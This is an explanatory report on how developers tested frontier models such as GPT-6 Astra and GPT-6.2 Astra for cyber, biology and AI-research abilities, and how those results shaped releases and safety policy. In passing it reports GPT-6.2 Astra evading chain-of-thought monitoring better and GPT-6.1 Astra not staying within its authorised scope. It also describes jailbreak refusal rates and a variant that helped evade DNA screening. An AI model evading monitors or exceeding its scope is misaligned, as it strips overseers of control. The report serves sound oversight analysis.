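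Each organisation also chooses its own tests, so values from different indexes can't be compared. On Epoch's index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have almost the same score. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's version has too few data points to show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is on the earlier trend or above it.

### Did GPT-6.2 Astra improve on GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At least five organisations, including OpenAI, tested the new model for dangerous abilities, and their results disagree. The results below from Irregular, Sequitur, and OpenAI's biology and AI research tests are taken from Mowshowitz's descriptions.

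| Tester | What it tested | Change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Breaking into one simulated company network | No change in success rate, since both solved it every time; median run 64% shorter and 61% cheaper |
| Irregular | Cyber attacks | No improvement |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and getting past DNA screening | Slightly higher on three tests, lower on three |
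| Sequitur Research | A long, simulated laboratory process | Large improvements |
| OpenAI | Biology tests for its thresholds | Slightly lower on the High tests, slightly higher overall on the Critical tests |
| OpenAI | AI research | Reached High, which GPT-6 Astra had not |
| OpenAI | Scientific work through a command line (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 9 points higher, at less than a third of the cost |

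AISI's result is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is more efficient. After allowing for the price cut, its median run cost about 44% less than GPT-6 Astra's. The shorter time is weaker evidence, because it also depends on how fast OpenAI's servers ran each model. AISI's test cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra can break into networks that GPT-6 Astra could not, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached the test's ceiling.

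Irregular's tests leave more room for scores to rise, at least if the company used the same suites as before. GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve 140 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges. A model that only works faster might not solve any of them, because many may depend on an insight it lacks. Irregular's result would then be compatible with AISI's.

Mowshowitz's summary does not say whether Irregular reran GPT-6 Astra. If Irregular compared the new model's score with the September score, updates to the targets could have made the challenges harder and hidden a real gain.

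SecureBio describes the changes in biological ability from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra as mixed, with no distinct step up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher on the Virology Capabilities Test. But the four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested ranged from about 59% to 62%, even though they shared a checkpoint. Different safeguards or ordinary variation between runs can therefore move the score by as much as the apparent gain.

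OpenAI's biology test results agree with SecureBio's, which is not surprising because both sets of tests rely heavily on short questions about laboratory work. OpenAI also adjusted how readily the new model refuses high-risk requests, which could account for small drops on tests that count refusals as wrong answers. Sequitur's result does not contradict the other two, because its test of a long process measured something different.

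GPT-6.2 Astra's clearest gains over GPT-6 Astra are on long tasks where it can use tools and check its own progress. These include Sequitur's laboratory process, scientific work through a command line, and OpenAI's NanoGPT test, where the gain was large. But GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at getting past DNA screening, which also takes several steps. Irregular's long attack scenarios did not show the expected improvement either, although GPT-6 Astra had already solved nine of the ten at least once.

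GPT-6.2 Astra therefore probably did improve, mainly in efficiency and in some kinds of long technical work, while its knowledge of biology stayed about the same. It is still uncertain whether it can carry out cyber attacks that GPT-6 Astra could not. Irregular could get a much clearer answer by running both models on the same FrontierCyber snapshot, at the same time and with several token budgets. If GPT-6.2 Astra solved more challenges only at the smaller budgets, the gain would be in efficiency. If it also solved more at the largest budget, it could do things that GPT-6 Astra could not.

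## How do the results decide whether a model is released?

Capability tests usually determine the conditions of a release, not whether it happens. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to strengthen the model's safeguards and then judge whether they are good enough. In 2026, strong results on cyber tests led Anthropic to keep one model from the public, while OpenAI released another model broadly but restricted its most dangerous abilities.

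### Ruling out and ruling in

To rule out a dangerous ability, testers show that the model fails an easier task, one that any model with the ability could do. Failing a harder task wouldn't rule the ability out, because a model could fail it and still be dangerous. OpenAI used this argument to place GPT-6 Astra below the Critical level in biology, after the model scored below the company's thresholds on four prediction tasks that are easier than designing a pathogen.

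To show that a model has a dangerous ability, testers need a task at least as hard as the harm the threshold describes. Astra came close to completing such a task when it found unknown flaws in a browser and used them to take over the computer running it. That is much of what OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes, so OpenAI did not have to infer the ability from an easier task.

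The same test can rarely support both the argument that a model is safe and the argument that it is dangerous. Astra outscored most virologists on troubleshooting questions, so OpenAI can no longer cite a lack of troubleshooting knowledge as a reason to think the model is safe. But the score doesn't prove that Astra could help a novice make a weapon.

Many models do too well on the tests for developers to rule out dangerous abilities, but the results are too indirect to confirm them. Developers then usually act as if the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology on this basis, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

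The reason is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold, M the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe, and S the cost of putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one. The developer should act as if the model is over the threshold when:

p × M > (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p > S / (S + M)

If missing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. Nobody knows the size of these harms precisely, but this calculation shows why a developer can be right to treat a model as dangerous even when it is probably safe.

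Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to security. Precautionary verdicts also make the labels less informative, because a reader who sees only "High" cannot tell whether the developer demonstrated the ability or failed to rule it out. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and it applied that label as a precaution.

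One test is rarely enough for either argument. In its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommends basing the verdict on several tests and other evidence. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination is sufficient.

When a model scores near a threshold, a few test problems can change which side it falls on. On OpenAI's test of debugging past research experiments, Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41 problems, with each problem worth 2.4 points. OpenAI says this was below its mark for High in AI self-improvement. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High.

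### Who decides, and on what document

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development and use into three stages: research in sandboxes, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, written arguments backed by evidence that a model's risks are acceptable. The system card summarizes the tests and verdicts for the public.

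The review before internal use matters because a Critical model can cause harm before any customer has it. Someone could steal it, or it could attack systems while doing work for OpenAI's staff. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass tests of its behavior and go through a period of restricted use.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders cannot assume that the group reviewed a particular determination.

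At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer use a risk report covering the company's models to decide whether to release a model. Each new model's system card lists the conclusions about that model.

Google DeepMind's framework also uses safety cases, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. The company sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level to give itself time to prepare, since strengthening safeguards can take longer than the time between two model releases. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks but had not reached the critical level, and that the company was speeding up its work on mitigations.

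In September 2026, Google released its most recent flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a restricted group first. A restricted launch is weak evidence that a model did worryingly well on dangerous-capability tests, because companies also limit access for commercial reasons or because they lack computing power.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI took less than four weeks to go from its first public warning about Astra to the model's release.

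| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 6 | Concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity |
| August 7 | Announced this and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, which it had held back after the Hugging Face incident |
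| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level |
| September 3 | Published the system card and began the release |

The precautionary verdict had more effect than the final one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company was isolating its test environments, restricting network access, encrypting the model's weights and monitoring every use of Astra as an agent before it had proof that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that proof, it would have begun this work only two days before the release.

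OpenAI's delays that summer had two separate causes. It stopped some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The pause on August 7 was a response to Astra's test results. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, as saying that staff could not continue their training runs until the runs met the new requirements.

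Once OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical, the release decision depended on whether the company could show that its safeguards would stop people from misusing the model and stop the model from taking harmful actions by itself. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten different attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers and OpenAI's account monitoring, but the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. OpenAI judged that its safeguards together "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it did not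 give a minimum acceptable refusal rate in its announcement.

OpenAI then gave different users different levels of access. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that at launch the model would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems, but not with creating exploits. A small group of testers got access to the advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to approved defenders through its Daybreak programme.

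### Does the wording settle whether Astra was Critical?

OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

One of the two ways a model can meet the Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. OpenAI's published expert tests cover only two hardened targets, which may not count as "many". Irregular tested far more targets, but it reported that none of those Astra defeated was fully hardened.

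The alternative criterion is that the model devises and carries out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. This doesn't require attacks on many systems, and OpenAI gave Astra little more than a goal, the software and some tools. However, "novel" is also open to interpretation. Astra found new flaws, but breaking out of a browser and then taking control of the computer is a familiar kind of attack.

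The industry also has no agreed standard for "hardened". The Frontier Model Forum reports limited consensus even on what counts as best practice in security. OpenAI and Irregular could therefore disagree about whether Astra met the threshold, even if they agreed on everything it did.

The published evidence does not fully prove that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold, because it does not establish the "many" in the threshold's definition. But it clearly shows that OpenAI could not rule Critical out. Treating Astra as Critical was the right decision, since OpenAI would have needed much the same safeguards either way. UK AISI later found that Astra could take control of AISI's hardened practice network on every attempt, which supports the decision, although nobody was defending the network.

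The distinction would matter much more if reaching Critical prohibited a release. OpenAI would then have a strong commercial reason to interpret "many" narrowly, and the wording would allow that.

### Similar results, different releases

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview, even though its policy has no cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model for cyber defence. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

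Anthropic said it needed better safeguards to block Mythos Preview's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them first on a less risky Claude Opus model. The restricted release therefore depended on when the safeguards would be ready as well as on what the model could do. It let defenders start fixing flaws while Anthropic worked on the safeguards that a wider release would need. The announcement does not cite the scaling policy as the reason for the limit.

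Six months later, Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access for approved security professionals. All three include Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks on cyber work than other users face. Anthropic now had to decide who should have these abilities and how closely to check those people.

OpenAI's verdicts in 2026 also led to several kinds of release.

| Model | Verdict | Access |
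|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Released with safeguards for High |
| GPT-5.6 | Below Critical in cybersecurity | Limited preview, then wider release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology | Broad release with advanced cyber work restricted |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cybersecurity | Selected, approved security customers |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | The same as GPT-6 Astra, plus High in AI self-improvement | Broad release with more monitoring |

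Less capable models do not always get a wider release, because a government can limit a release that the developer's own policy would allow. GPT-5.6 was below OpenAI's Critical threshold, but thezvi writes in *GPT-5.6* that at first only users approved by the White House could have it.

GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra have the same rating, but GPT-6 Cyber is meant for exploit work that Astra refuses. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its programme for approved security testing, and planned to extend access to the programme's other customers. For this model, OpenAI relies more on vetting users and less on refusals.

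Restricting access does much less to reduce the danger of AI self-improvement. OpenAI's threshold concerns how much a model speeds up OpenAI's own research, and its researchers can use GPT-6.2 Astra whether or not customers can. The relevant safeguards are therefore mostly internal, such as monitoring the model and checking its conduct. thezvi thinks OpenAI's steps would not be enough when it mattered most. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, which weakens one of the safeguards that reaching High is supposed to trigger.

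OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already released a model rated Critical that it considered well behaved, so Astra's behaviour seems to have mattered more than its abilities. Tests of how a model tends to behave (propensity tests) can therefore stop a release that the model's capability rating alone would have allowed.

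### What outside testers can change

SecureBio had 22 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's release, and its work shows how much an outside tester can influence in that time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access |
| October 30 | SecureBio reports that one variant rarely refuses to help evade DNA screening when the biological classifiers are off |
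| November 6 | SecureBio receives updated variants from OpenAI |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |
| December 2 | SecureBio publishes a summary and its full report |

OpenAI corrected this in an updated variant. Variants with full production safeguards had refused every request on that test from the start, so an ordinary customer would probably not have got the help. But SecureBio points out that an attacker may get past the classifiers, and that developers may switch them off for approved users. The correction is useful in those cases because the model's own refusals are then the main remaining barrier.

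A developer can adjust refusals in a week, as OpenAI did here, but it can't run an eight-week laboratory trial or repeat months of training to remove a dangerous ability in that time. If SecureBio's final report had described a serious new problem, OpenAI would have had to deal with it in four days or delay the release. Testing that starts a few weeks before launch is therefore much better for finding gaps in safeguards than for changing the developer's conclusion about what a model can do. Developers would have more time to act on the findings if they also gave testers earlier checkpoints.

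The public usually learns about this testing only after the model is released. SecureBio published its report 15 days after the release, a day after UK AISI announced its results on the hardened practice network. Publishing after release gives testers time to check their results and protects sensitive details, but it means outsiders can rarely challenge a release decision before the developer carries it out.

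### Are the frameworks strict enough?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A policy that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so higher standards were already practical.

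These grades measure written commitments, so they would be too low for a company that does more than it promises and too high for one that ignores its promises. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their policies, so the individual scores are out of date, but the criticisms still apply to several of the decisions made in 2026.

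One criticism is that developers judge their own models. Only one of the twelve developers, Anthropic, described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. In the developers' defence, OpenAI has announced verdicts it could have avoided, and thezvi gives it credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High. Outside testers can also contradict a developer in public, as METR did with Anthropic.

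That defence is fair, but admitting that a model crossed a threshold has so far had fairly minor consequences for developers. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. The people making that judgement would face much more pressure if it kept a flagship model off the market for a year. Self-grading is also more worrying when a developer rules a danger out, because the conclusion depends on how hard its testers tried. Outsiders can't see that effort as easily as they can see a working exploit once the flaw is fixed.

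Critics also object that the thresholds are vague. All twelve developers scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. The Frontier Model Forum itself says developers have no agreed definition of "significant" uplift.

Replacing thresholds described in words with fixed scores would make the verdicts easier to check, but models would soon score near the maximum, as they did on OpenAI's earlier cyber tests. A company could also raise or lower its model's score on a fixed test without changing the danger much. In biology, OpenAI makes a reasonable compromise by keeping the threshold in words and publishing a numerical mark for each test, so that readers can see when a verdict departs from the numbers. Its Critical verdict in cybersecurity would be easier to assess if OpenAI had said in advance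 how many hardened targets counted as "many".

Even a careful policy can become hard to apply as models improve. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to release that model under its existing safeguards, but he thought the company's process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers about Opus 5.

The most serious criticism is that a company can rewrite its rules when they become inconvenient. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped the original pledge to pause if safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Frontier Model Forum listed a cybersecurity threshold for Anthropic as of January 2026, but the company's current policy has none.

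There is a case for tying a pause to competitors' progress. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's pause may do little to protect the public and could leave the more careful company behind. But every company can make the same argument, and Stelling and colleagues warn that developers who measure their risk against one another could weaken their standards together.

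Developers sometimes need to revise a policy to correct it. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August because the Hugging Face incident had exposed false assumptions in it. But Stelling and colleagues found that several commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Developers could make it easier to tell corrections from weakened commitments by publishing a list of changes with a reason for each, and by applying the old rules to any model already under review.

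Crossing a threshold changes a model's safeguards much more often than it stops a release. Developers can reply that they designed most thresholds to work this way. Defenders can use a model that finds software flaws, so withholding it from everyone would also leave flaws unfixed. Developers did restrict Astra, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber because of what those models could do.

Safeguards can justify a release only if they are strong enough, which the developers again judge for themselves. They can't justify releasing an open-weight model, because users can remove them. Developers of open-weight models therefore need a threshold that can prevent a release.

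### What the law requires

The law now requires some developers to have a framework and makes breaking that framework riskier. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have to assess and reduce those risks. They can show that they comply by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified standards.

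California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

Neither the EU law nor California's sets a test score above which a developer may not release a model. The developer still chooses most of the tests and interprets the results. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would violate California's law, especially when a company writes in its framework that it "may consider" a pause. Fining a company for breaking its own rules also gives it a reason to write vaguer ones, unless regulators set minimum standards for what the rules must contain.
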